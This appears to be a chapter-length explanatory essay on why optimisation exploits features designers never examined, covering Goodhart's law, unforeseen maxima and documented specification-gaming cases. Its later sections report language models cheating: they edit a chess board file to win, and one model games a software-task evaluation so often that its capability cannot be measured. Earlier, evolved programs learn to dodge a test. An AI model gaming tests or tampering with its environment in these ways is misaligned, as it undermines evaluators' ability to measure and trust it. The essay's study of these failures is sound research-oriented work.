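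Changing a system's environment still doesn't always reveal its goal, because its behaviour also depends on its beliefs. Levine describes a pizza delivery drone whose map marks a motorway as the customer's address. It sets the pizza down in traffic, as a drone whose goal was to cause a crash might. Without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs.

### Goal-directedness in language models

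When a language model fails to reach a goal, it may not be pursuing the goal, or it may not be capable of reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these by asking how far a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

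If random building gave towers averaging 15 centimetres, and full use of the model's abilities would give 17, then a model that built to 16 centimetres would score 0.5.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with errors of about 10 per cent. It could measure each block any number of times. The researchers separately tested how well the model could estimate a single block's height, then simulated the towers that a builder with that accuracy would choose. In March and April 2025, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since replaced by newer ones. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor tower without doing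 so.

Another task comes closer to testing for aim. The model stacked blocks into a tower that was set in advance to fall at a certain height, and it could then rebuild or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, those that scored higher on the main tasks tended to rebuild more. Everitt and colleagues point out that the tests measure only pursuit of the goal stated in the prompt. A model that training has pushed towards short answers may stop measuring early because it is pursuing brevity, and would score low as a result.

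*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on mazes written out as text. Rotating a maze, reflecting it or swapping the start with the goal made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Removing the door in this way is close to the test in *Discovering Agents*. The fall from 100 to 17 per cent suggests that the model fetched the key mostly to open the door, but also has a slight tendency to pick up keys even when they are useless. The researchers guess that it learned to associate keys with progress in games.

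They also checked whether the model made the drone's kind of error. They trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity, then compared the model's moves with the best moves on this reconstructed map. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be luck, because in an open maze two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. The researchers couldn't reliably change the model's moves by altering its internal activity at single points, so they haven't established that the map guides the moves. Even so, a wrong turn is poor evidence that a model isn't trying to get out of the maze.

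### Testing one unexpected action

These ideas suggest a way to investigate a single surprise. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner stops halfway through the living room and drives into the hall. A wheel may have slipped, or the robot may have been heading for its charger in the hall. An investigator should write down the suspected goal before testing anything, because people can always think of a goal afterwards that fits wherever the robot went.

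The next test is to repeat the run several times from the same spot with the same battery level. If the software uses random numbers, each run needs a new seed, since the old one may only replay the first run. If the robot goes somewhere different each time, a slip or a random choice becomes more likely. If it always drives into the hall, that rules out a single slip but not a worn wheel that always pulls to the left.

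The next test is to block the robot's route by closing the door between the living room and the hall, while leaving open a longer way through the kitchen. A robot with a worn wheel will push against the door or wander off, while one that is heading for the charger should get there through the kitchen once it detects that the door is shut.

The robot might also reach the charger by wandering. Running it with the door closed and the charger's signal off shows how often that happens. Suppose it reaches the charger in one of every eight such runs, but in three out of three with the signal on. Wandering would produce three successes in a row with a probability of 1 in 512. If a robot looking for its charger would manage the detour nine times in ten, the probability of three successes in a row would be 73 per cent. The result is therefore about 370 times as probable if the robot is aiming for the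 charger. Someone who had given that explanation a 1 per cent chance should now give it nearly 80 per cent.

Moving the charger to the bedroom tests whether the robot is aiming for the charger. If it still drives to the hall, it is either aiming for something else there or following a habit, like the model that picked up a useless key.

Failing to find the second route is weaker evidence than finding it. The robot may not be able to get over the kitchen threshold, which you can check by ordering it to go that way. Or it may be following a fixed rule, such as "turn left when the battery is low", that training selected because the charger was usually on the left. Blocking the door won't reveal this, but retraining the robot in a home where the charger is on the right would.

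## Why does optimisation find features its designer never examined?

A vacuum cleaner that turns left when its battery is low relies on where the charger stood in one home, which its makers may never have considered. An *unexamined feature* is a property of the environment that affects the score but that the designer did not take into account. An ordinary search can come to rely on one.

Suppose an engineer has a computer try out thousands of policies for a new robot vacuum in a test flat. She scores each policy by the weight of dirt in the robot's bin after an hour. When she chose this score, she thought about routes, brush speeds and battery life, and expected a thorough robot to collect about 30 grams. She didn't think about the flat's potted plant, which sits on a low stand, because no robot she had watched had ever touched it. Under one policy, the robot takes corners too wide, knocks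 the plant over and vacuums up 200 grams of soil.

The scales weigh whatever is in the bin, so the plant affects the score whether or not the engineer considered it. The search program receives only a list of policies with a weight beside each. The list doesn't show that 30 grams came from the carpet and 200 from a flowerpot, or that the engineer wanted only what was on the carpet. The program therefore keeps the policy that knocks over the plant, using the same comparison that would have selected a better cleaning route.

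An *exploit* is an action or design that scores high by a route the designer did not intend. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, and compares such results to stories in which a genie follows the exact wording of a wish.

### One design in ten thousand

Suppose an exploit turns up in one of every 10,000 randomly generated designs and outscores every intended solution. Someone who generates a single design has a 0.01 per cent chance of getting the exploit. A search that generates n designs independently and keeps the best one returns the exploit whenever it has generated it at least once, since nothing else scores higher. The probability of that is

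P = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>n</sup>.

| Designs generated | Chance that the best one is the exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Each design is the result of chance, but the winner among 50,000 is almost certain to be an exploit. About five of the designs are exploits, which is too few to affect the average much, but the search returns the highest-scoring design. By contrast, when someone averages more and more noisy measurements, unusual ones have less effect and the average settles near the typical value.

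Spot checks can therefore mislead. An engineer who checks 100 random designs before the search has a 99% chance of finding no exploit. If she then runs the search over 50,000 designs, it will almost certainly return an exploit.

Someone who knows how often exploits occur can be nearly certain that a search will return one without knowing which. Suppose there are ten exploits with different scores, and each occurs in one design per 100,000. Together they make up one design in 10,000, so a search over 50,000 designs returns one of them 99.3 per cent of the time, but it finds the highest-scoring one only 39 per cent of the time. A search over 500,000 designs finds the highest-scoring exploit 99.3 per cent of the time, so anyone who knows the scores can predict the result more easily.

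A search can find features its designer never examined without being more capable than the designer. Deep Blue surprised people because it played chess better than they did, but a program that draws designs at random and keeps the best one can surprise them with no skill at all. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* allows that a system less competent than people overall can still surprise them by searching where they have difficulty looking. It suggests that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things can be viewed this way.

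*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) contrasts acting at random with optimising a random objective. If an untrained neural network with random settings controls a humanoid robot, the robot will probably fall over and lie there. Suppose instead that the network supplies the objective by scoring every camera image, and that a robot far more capable than any human does everything it can to raise the score. The world that scores highest may look nothing like the present one, and reaching it would probably be a catastrophe. The network is equally arbitrary in both cases, but only the optimising robot can do much damage.

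### Searches that climb

Most training methods make small changes to a design that already scores fairly well and keep the changes that help, rather than starting afresh each time. The blog post *Counting arguments and AI* points out that success then depends on whether the search can keep finding improvements, however large the space of designs may be. It gives the example of green opsin, a protein so long that it is very unlikely to arise from scratch, but which is quite easy to make from red opsin.

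Suppose a design has 20 switches and the exploit needs all of them on. About one random design in a million meets this condition. If each switch raises the score a little, a search can flip the switches one at a time, keep the flips that help, and reach the exploit within 20 trials. If the score rises only when all 20 are on, single flips give no guidance, and the search needs something like a million guesses.

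The plant could be an example of either. If a light bump shakes a few crumbs of soil onto the floor, harder bumps will score better and better until the pot tips over. If a light bump only jams the robot against the stand, the score falls and the search moves away. An exploit's rarity among random designs is therefore a poor guide to how soon a climbing search will find it.

### Unforeseen maxima

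Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry by Yudkowsky and others, describes the engineer's mistake in general terms. A designer wants some benefit V and gives the machine a score U. Among the policies she has thought of, π<sub>1</sub> has the highest expected score, and it also brings plenty of V, so she expects the machine to choose π<sub>1</sub>. But the machine searches a larger set that also contains a policy π<sub>0</sub>, for which

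E[U | π<sub>0</sub>] > E[U | π<sub>1</sub>].

If π<sub>0</sub> produces much less V than π<sub>1</sub>, or does harm, the better search gives the designer a worse result. In the test flat, U is the weight in the bin, V is clean floors, π<sub>1</sub> is thorough cleaning and π<sub>0</sub> is knocking over the plant.

The entry's main example comes from a 2009 talk by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. He proposed that an AI should maximise its gain in compressing the data from its senses, by finding ever shorter descriptions of what it observes. He thought this would lead it to do science and make art. Yudkowsky suggested that it would instead build devices that encrypt long runs of ones or zeros and later reveal the key. A million encrypted zeros look patternless, so they take about a million bits to store. With the key, they shrink to a short instruction, and the machine gains nearly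 a million bits of compression without learning anything of interest. Nobody has built such a machine, but the example shows that an option can score far higher than the intended one on the designer's own measure.

### Why the highest score lies at an extreme

A companion entry, *Edge instantiation*, which Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, adds that the highest score tends to be at an extreme of the possible options. It discusses Bill Hibbard's suggestion that AIs should have the goal of making people smile, which they would learn from pictures of smiling faces. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough AI would fill space with microscopic smiley faces. With a fixed amount of material, halving the diameter of a face gives eight times as many faces, so the highest count comes from the smallest face that still qualifies.

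The entry distinguishes this from ambiguity. A machine that picked at random from everything that looks like a smiling face might well surprise its designer, but the faces would vary in size. A machine that selects for as many faces as possible produces the smallest size every time.

An option is no longer an unforeseen maximum once the designer thinks of it, but edge instantiation can persist even after she has tried to rule it out. Suppose a machine has to fill a cauldron that needs four buckets of water, and its score rises with the amount of water. It floods the building. The designer changes the score to 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, so that extra water adds nothing to the score. The machine may still take extreme precautions, such as building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, because they raise the chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

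In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, optimising it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This is harmful if people care about one of those variables.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total benefit is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers score the system on ad revenue plus engagement quality.

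Suppose none of the four attributes can fall below zero, and each attribute in the score starts at 3 while each of the others starts at 6. The table shows one route to the highest score.

| Ad revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

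At first the higher score helps, so a designer who stopped watching at 10 would think the score an excellent measure. But the last step raises the score by 1 per cent and cuts the total by 12 per cent.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the neglected attributes end at their minimum. If the system stopped with some well-being left, it would not have reached its highest score, because it could still give up a little well-being and use the freed attention for ad revenue.

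The proof depends on the attributes competing for something limited. If the colour of the logo affects neither the score nor the limit, nothing pushes it to an extreme, and it may be left to chance. An extreme needn't be harmful either. If the limit applied to the sum of the four attributes instead of the sum of their squares, each unit of well-being given up would add exactly one unit of ad revenue, and the total would stay the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can grow without bound, but only if the neglected attributes can fall far enough and such one-for-one exchanges cannot continue forever.

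The forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* questions whether Russell's claim holds when the objective only requires some variables to take plausible values, rather than the highest or lowest. The capped cauldron suggests that a system can still produce extremes by trying to make an ordinary result more certain.

### The forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for a goal, can stop it from tracking the goal.

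In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random error. Choosing the highest M selects for large errors as well as large values of G. Suppose G and the error are both normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 candidates then scores about 3.5 on average, but its true value is about 1.8. The best of 10,000 scores about 5.4, with a true value of about 2.7. A larger search widens the gap between the winner's score and its true value, but still finds a better candidate on average.

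In *extremal* Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Height generally helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. One cause is a proxy that was too simple from the start. Suppose a crop's yield is 10x − x<sup>2</sup>, where x is the dose of fertiliser, and a farmer has only tried doses up to 1. The rule "yield is 10x" is off by at most 1 in that range, but at a dose of 10 it predicts a yield of 100 when the actual yield is 0. Another cause is that the system itself behaves differently in the new region. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate up to the speed it was designed for but read too low above it.

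Measuring the winner a second time helps to separate the two. If half of a high score was noise, a second measurement will average half that score, but the robot that knocks over plants will collect 200 grams again once somebody repots the plant. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a research agenda on agents that are part of the world they act in, describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat, since Bayes' rule can correct for the expected error, and extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate, because the change in behaviour is sharp and typical outputs give no sign of it.

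The boundary between them depends partly on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, M = G + error, and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, and more selection makes the result worse. The flowerpot is an error of this kind because it occurs in few designs but adds far more to the score than any improvement in cleaning could.

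The remaining forms are *causal* and *adversarial*. In causal Goodhart, acting on the world changes the relationship that justified the proxy. For example, someone may choose a windy site for a wind farm, then build so many windmills that they slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a possible case from language models. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a learned score may come to reward length, and selecting for that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

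In adversarial Goodhart, somebody else exploits the measure for their own ends. In the usual example, which may not be true, the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this case, the breeders find and change a cause of the measured quantity that had stayed constant in the situation the authorities considered. The plant is also such a cause, since it had stood still in every run the engineer imagined.

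*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to an earlier version of this scheme, argues that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second point seems right, at least for explaining exploits, because regressional Goodhart comes from chance errors in the measurement, whereas an exploit really does satisfy the measure.

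### When the mechanism fails

In a small closed domain, the designer can examine everything the search could find. In noughts and crosses, players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and a computer can check them all in moments. Arbital adds that this holds only while the program is confined to the board, because a program that could reach the internet might pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

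A large domain can also be safe from surprises if searching it makes no progress. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem rich when more computing power improves on the best solution so far. A combination lock isn't rich, because every wrong code fails equally and a search will probably find nothing unless it can try nearly all the codes.

Optimisation also doesn't find unexamined features when the search stays close to solutions people already understand. A program that only adjusts the brush speed by up to 10 per cent, on a route that avoids the plant, will never find the soil. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, even a very uninformative score can be useful if optimisation is weak enough.

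Finally, the highest score may belong to the intended solution. The arithmetic of the 10,000 designs then helps the designer. If the best cleaning route turns up once in 10,000 designs and nothing outscores it, a search over 50,000 finds it 99.3 per cent of the time. The route may depend on features the designer never examined, such as a slope in the floor that gathers dust in one corner, and still do what she wants. Chess engines are similar, since their programmers want them to win, however strange the moves.

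A score that is nearly right may still be highest for the wrong behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a case where the proxy gives a reward for the goal and a small reward for a step on the way to it. Suppose, for example, that reaching the goal gives 100 points, and a system then needs 100 steps on average to reach it again. Pursuing the goal scores about 1 point per step. If the designer mistakenly gives 5 points for each step spent at the halfway stage, a system that stays there scores five times as much and never reaches the goal.

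### Did the designer simply miss something?

A sceptic may find this less mysterious than the names suggest. On this view, the engineer forgot the plant, which anyone who had walked round the flat could have moved, and calling the result unforeseeable excuses ordinary carelessness.

Much of this objection is right, but it implies that chance didn't produce the result. If the engineer could have found the exploit by looking, it was already there. The objection also implies that the surprise is a fact about her, and Lehman and colleagues likewise define surprise by the experimenter's expectations. They warn that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know about it, so the plant seems obvious to anyone who has just read the example.

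Looking harder is good advice, though it can be difficult to follow. Inspecting 50,000 designs at a minute each would take more than 100 eight-hour days. The sceptic's best point is that an engineer needn't inspect them one by one, because a single question can cover a huge number of possible exploits. For example, asking whether anything besides floor dirt can get into the bin covers the plant, the ashes in the fireplace and the cat's litter tray.

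Marklund and colleagues think that it often would. They accept that a designer can usually rule out any particular failure after noticing it, but argue that there are too many to list in advance. Their theorem gives a minimum for the information about the designer's wishes that a safe score must contain when an extremely capable system optimises it:

bits ≥ D / p.

Here p is the chance, averaged over the environments such a system might face, that it could bring about the specific outcome that is most attainable on average. D measures how far the required performance exceeds what optimising an arbitrary objective would achieve. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, so she has to provide for about 1/p different outcomes.

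Suppose she requires 0.5 on a scale where 1 is ideal, and an arbitrary objective would give 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by guessing, without measurements, that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that a safe score would have to cover millions or billions of them. The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. They extend it to groups of similar outcomes, but still treat the groups as unrelated. The engineer's question about the bin, however, works because spilled soil, ashes and cat litter are bad for the same reason.

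Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* offers reasons, which it describes as speculative, why people may not think to ask about unusual options. People trying to open a stuck jar don't consider dynamite, because they search only among options they would be willing to use. They may also stop once they have shown that a policy raises the score, without asking whether another would raise it more. The entry acknowledges that the jar argument may prove too much, since chess players do look for moves they would hate their opponent to make. It suggests that this takes a deliberate effort to adopt the opponent's aims, which people may not make for a machine they feel warmly about.

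During the questions after the talk, Yudkowsky found an option that scored higher under Schmidhuber's proposal than art and science did: building devices to encrypt zeros. People can therefore foresee at least some of the options a designer misses. If Yudkowsky was right about the scores, a system that searched well enough would not settle for art and science. But it wouldn't necessarily build his devices either, because an option that neither man thought of might score higher still.

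## What do the documented cases show?

The test flat with the potted plant is invented, but engineers have been recording real cases since the 1990s. For each case, it helps to know the objective, which feature the search came to use, whether repeating the search gave the same result, and whether anyone foresaw that result or explained it afterwards.

### A circuit that used more than its wiring

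*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit that a computer designed by trial and error on a real chip. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can reset repeatedly. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, with no clock or outside components. A cell passes on a signal in a few nanoseconds, roughly a hundred thousand times faster than the tones complete a cycle, and many people thought the task was impossible.

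The program started with 50 random configurations. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order and measured the output voltage. In essence, the score was

score = |average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz|.

The program copied the best configuration unchanged into the next generation and made the other 49 by combining and mutating parents. Configurations with higher scores were more likely to be chosen as parents.

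Thompson had to adjust the scoring before the search worked. In earlier experiments, he had checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, and the search failed because small improvements did not raise the score. His equipment also measured the two tones slightly differently. Without a correction, useless circuits that copied the input to the output scored just well enough that the search got stuck on them.

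None of the first 50 circuits could do any part of the task. After 2,550 generations, the best circuit produced waveforms that Thompson thought would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By about generation 4,100, the output was a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 volts for the other.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson froze cells at a constant value and left them frozen if the circuit still worked. This left 32 cells that he could not freeze without impairing the circuit. Some of them had no connection through which they could affect the output. Freezing most of these caused only small faults, such as stray pulses, but freezing one disrupted the circuit badly. Thompson suspected that the cells were affecting their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers had intended the cells to switch cleanly between 0 and 1, but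 the search kept any other transistor behaviour that raised the score.

The explanation is still incomplete. Thompson later traced the influence of the unconnected cells to small delays in signals passing next to them. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* attributes the timing itself to a subtle property of the chip, possibly parasitic capacitance, which is charge that parts of a circuit store without being designed to.

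Thompson's measurements show a less fragile circuit than the one people often describe, which worked on only one chip at one temperature. Lehman and colleagues come close to that version. When Thompson moved the final population to a different region of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also worked perfectly across the 10-degree range it had been exposed to during the search. It faltered at 43 °C, when Thompson put a 60-watt bulb beside it, and at 23.5 °C, when he opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

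Thompson describes a single run, so his paper doesn't show how often a search would find the same trick. He had partly foreseen the result, since he removed the usual design rules so that the search could use the physical behaviour of the silicon. He also expected dependence on one piece of silicon to be a problem, though he couldn't have said which cells would be involved.

### The oscillator that was a radio

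Bird and Layzell describe a search for a circuit that would oscillate steadily at 25 kHz. It had ten transistors to work with and none of the capacitors that engineers normally use to set the timing. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score for frequency alone would have given the search nothing to climb. Layzell therefore gave partial credit for any strong output, even noise:

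score = a + k × (f<sub>min</sub> / f<sub>max</sub>) × (f<sub>target</sub> − |f<sub>target</sub> − f|).

Here *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency and *k* is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest frequency, over 20 samples taken within about two milliseconds, gives steadier frequencies a higher score. At 60 Hz or below, the circuit's score was just *a*, because British mains electricity hums at 50 Hz and Layzell didn't want to reward a circuit for picking up that hum.

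Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well with a weak output whose frequency fluctuated. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, which stayed steady enough during the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score. The tracks of the printed circuit board acted as an aerial. When someone brought a hand close to one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

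Layzell had thought of one outside signal and excluded it, but missed another. Bird and Layzell don't report how many circuits became radios. Other circuits in the same laboratory relied on other equipment. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to ground. Layzell confirmed this with a simulation in which a plain resistance replaced the oscilloscope and the circuit worked. Some genuine oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. These cases support a general claim about searches on real hardware better than one radio would, because the circuits relied on a different feature of their surroundings in each case, and the designer had examined none of those features.

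The oscillators that worked as Layzell intended are harder to explain than the radio. Swapping their transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent, and a simulation that included all the stray capacitance he expected did not oscillate at all.

### Surprises inside simulations

A simulated search can surprise people even if, as Bird and Layzell argue, it can use only the interactions that its programmers put in. Programmers also put in mistakes, and combinations of rules whose effects they haven't worked out. Most of the 32 anecdotes in Lehman and colleagues' collection come from simulations. The table gives four.

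| Objective | Feature used | Evidence that it recurred | Had anyone foreseen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a sorting program so that it passes tests for sorted output | The tests accepted an empty list as sorted | None reported | The testers had not |
| Stop an aircraft on a carrier with little stress on plane and pilot | Forces too large for the computer to store rolled over to zero | Near-perfect scores appeared almost at once | No; the researcher expected a long search |
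| Copy yourself, in a system that removes any mutant that copies faster than its parent | The system tested mutants with the same inputs every time | After a fix, the programs got past the test another way | No; the researcher expected copying rates to stay level |
| Score highly in the video game Q*bert | A bug that stopped the game advancing and kept awarding points | None reported across separate runs | No; even the game's original developers hadn't known of it |

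The researchers explained the first three. They found the sequence of moves that set off the Q*bert bug, but not why the game behaved that way.

The self-copying programs have the most to do with randomness. Charles Ofria wanted to study resistance to mutation without letting the programs become faster, so he measured each mutant's copying speed in a separate test. The programs evolved to recognise the test's inputs and stop copying, which made them look slow. Ofria then gave the test the same mix of inputs as the normal environment. The programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50 per cent chance of slipping through the test, and afterwards it could copy faster. Like Anna's bluffs in poker, the behaviour was random in each instance, but selection had favoured randomising because it helped the programs get past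 the test.

In another case, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved wheeled robots to drive towards a light. They wondered whether the search would find a well-known design that steers smoothly, but many of the robots spun their way to the light instead. Watson and Ficici then found that a very large share of the possible settings produce spinning, whereas smooth steering needs a delicate balance, so anyone who had sampled the settings beforehand could have expected spinning. Spinning was also a good solution, as it still worked at high speed and got stuck in corners less often.

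The clearest example of a surprise that recurred is from NERO, a video game in which simulated robots "consistently evolved" a wiggle that carried them up vertical walls. The wiggle worked because of a little-known bug in the software that ran the game. For most of the other cases, nobody reports how many runs ended without a surprise.

That omission limits what the collection can prove. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose a set of "greatest hits". About 100 stories could come from 10,000 experiments that each had a 1 per cent chance of a memorable surprise, or from 200 experiments that each had a 50 per cent chance. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may well be right, but their evidence fits either rate, and they suggest surveying researchers to find out. Journals, by contrast, understate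 how often surprises occur, because researchers usually publish the final, successful experiment and leave out the failed attempts.

### Patterns that people don't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues used controlled experiments to study programs that label photographs. Researchers already knew that very slight changes to a picture's pixels could make such a program call a dog a cat, while people still saw a dog. Many thought this was a malfunction, but Ilyas and colleagues suspected that the program was using real patterns that people don't perceive.

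To test this, the researchers took small photographs in ten classes and altered each one slightly, so that a trained program would assign it to another class chosen at random. They then labelled each picture with its new class. A person would see a dog labelled "cat" or a ship labelled "frog" and think the labels were nonsense. The researchers trained a new program on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got about 63 per cent right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95 per cent after normal training.

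In a stricter version, the researchers relabelled every class as the next one on a list, so that all the dogs, for example, carried the same wrong label. What people could see in the pictures now consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the new program still got about 44 per cent right. The objective in each case was to predict labels, and the faint patterns helped with that. Altered pictures that fool one program also often fool others with a different design.

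Other researchers narrowed the claim. Preetum Nakkiran constructed altered pictures that fooled one program but not others, and from which a new program could learn nothing useful. Some of these errors are therefore malfunctions. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues reported that the faint patterns were of little use to programs trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture. The original experiment still shows that a program can succeed by using a feature that a person inspecting the data would never notice, but how much it uses such features seems to depend on its training.

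### Do stronger optimisers exploit more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt designed nine flawed scores for four simulated tasks: traffic control, epidemic response, blood-sugar control and a video game. For each task, they also kept a true score that the system never received. They then made the systems more capable, for example by using larger networks or training for longer.

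In one traffic task, the aim was short journeys, but the system's score was the cars' average speed. Smaller networks helped cars merge onto the motorway, while larger ones learned to hold cars back on the slip road. Suppose ten cars could all merge and drive at 60 kilometres an hour. If two wait at a standstill and the other eight drive at 90, the average rises to 72, even though two drivers make no progress.

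Pan and colleagues deliberately gave their systems flawed scores to optimise, so they expected exploits of some kind. They found that more capable systems often earned a higher flawed score and a lower true one. In some tasks the true score dropped suddenly once capability passed a certain point, so tests on weaker systems gave little warning. This did not happen with every flawed score they tried. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published later the same year, however, found that larger language models gained less from optimisation than smaller ones but did not over-optimise the learned score any more. Whether extra capability makes matters worse therefore depends on the flaw and on how the stronger system can exploit it.

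### Reasoning models told to win at chess

In February 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, told language models to win against a powerful chess engine. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game and edit the file that stored the board position. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of its games, and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 per cent. Only o1-preview won by cheating, in 6 per cent of its games. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after the researchers had told them that ordinary play wouldn't work.

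Editing the file is easy to explain as a way of carrying out the instruction, though it looks bizarre as a chess move. The models had almost no chance of beating the engine honestly, so nearly every way to win involved getting around the rules. Some of o1-preview's written reasoning included the statement that the task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. Bondarenko and colleagues foresaw this behaviour, having built the test to look for it, and Arbital had already published a warning that a game program with access to the outside world need not be limited to moves on the board.

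The experiment's instruction didn't forbid tampering, so it is debatable how far the models departed from what the researchers had asked. Also, o1-preview made no attempt to cheat in most of its games. A system that did whatever was most likely to produce a win would have tried every time, so winning can't have been the only influence on its choices.

### Eleven hours or 270?

By June 2026, exploits had become frequent enough to make a measurement unreliable. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the set contained more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses such results to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the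 time.

The objective was to pass the tasks, and the model used loopholes in them. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software for running agents. It normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, and R&D World reported that the estimate for Sol depended almost entirely on that decision.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
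|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours (interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Different rules for counting cheats can produce such a gap. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, with three honest successes, four cheats and three failures. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the cheats count as failures, 50 per cent if the tester discards them and 70 per cent if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50 per cent, so it could be shorter than 16 hours under the first rule, exactly 16 hours under the second and longer under the third. For Sol, discarding the cheating attempts also removed most of the evidence from several of the longest tasks, which helps to explain the very wide interval.

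METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Even the 11.3-hour figure could be too high, because METR counted any cheating it failed to detect as success. It may also understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to do some of the tasks on which it was caught cheating, all of which were counted as failures. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's raw written reasoning, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.

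METR already had a rule for handling cheating, so nobody there can have been surprised that a model cheated, but the frequency was new. Testers who know only that loopholes exist can still end up without a usable result if the model exploits them often enough on the most important tasks.

### The Hugging Face incident

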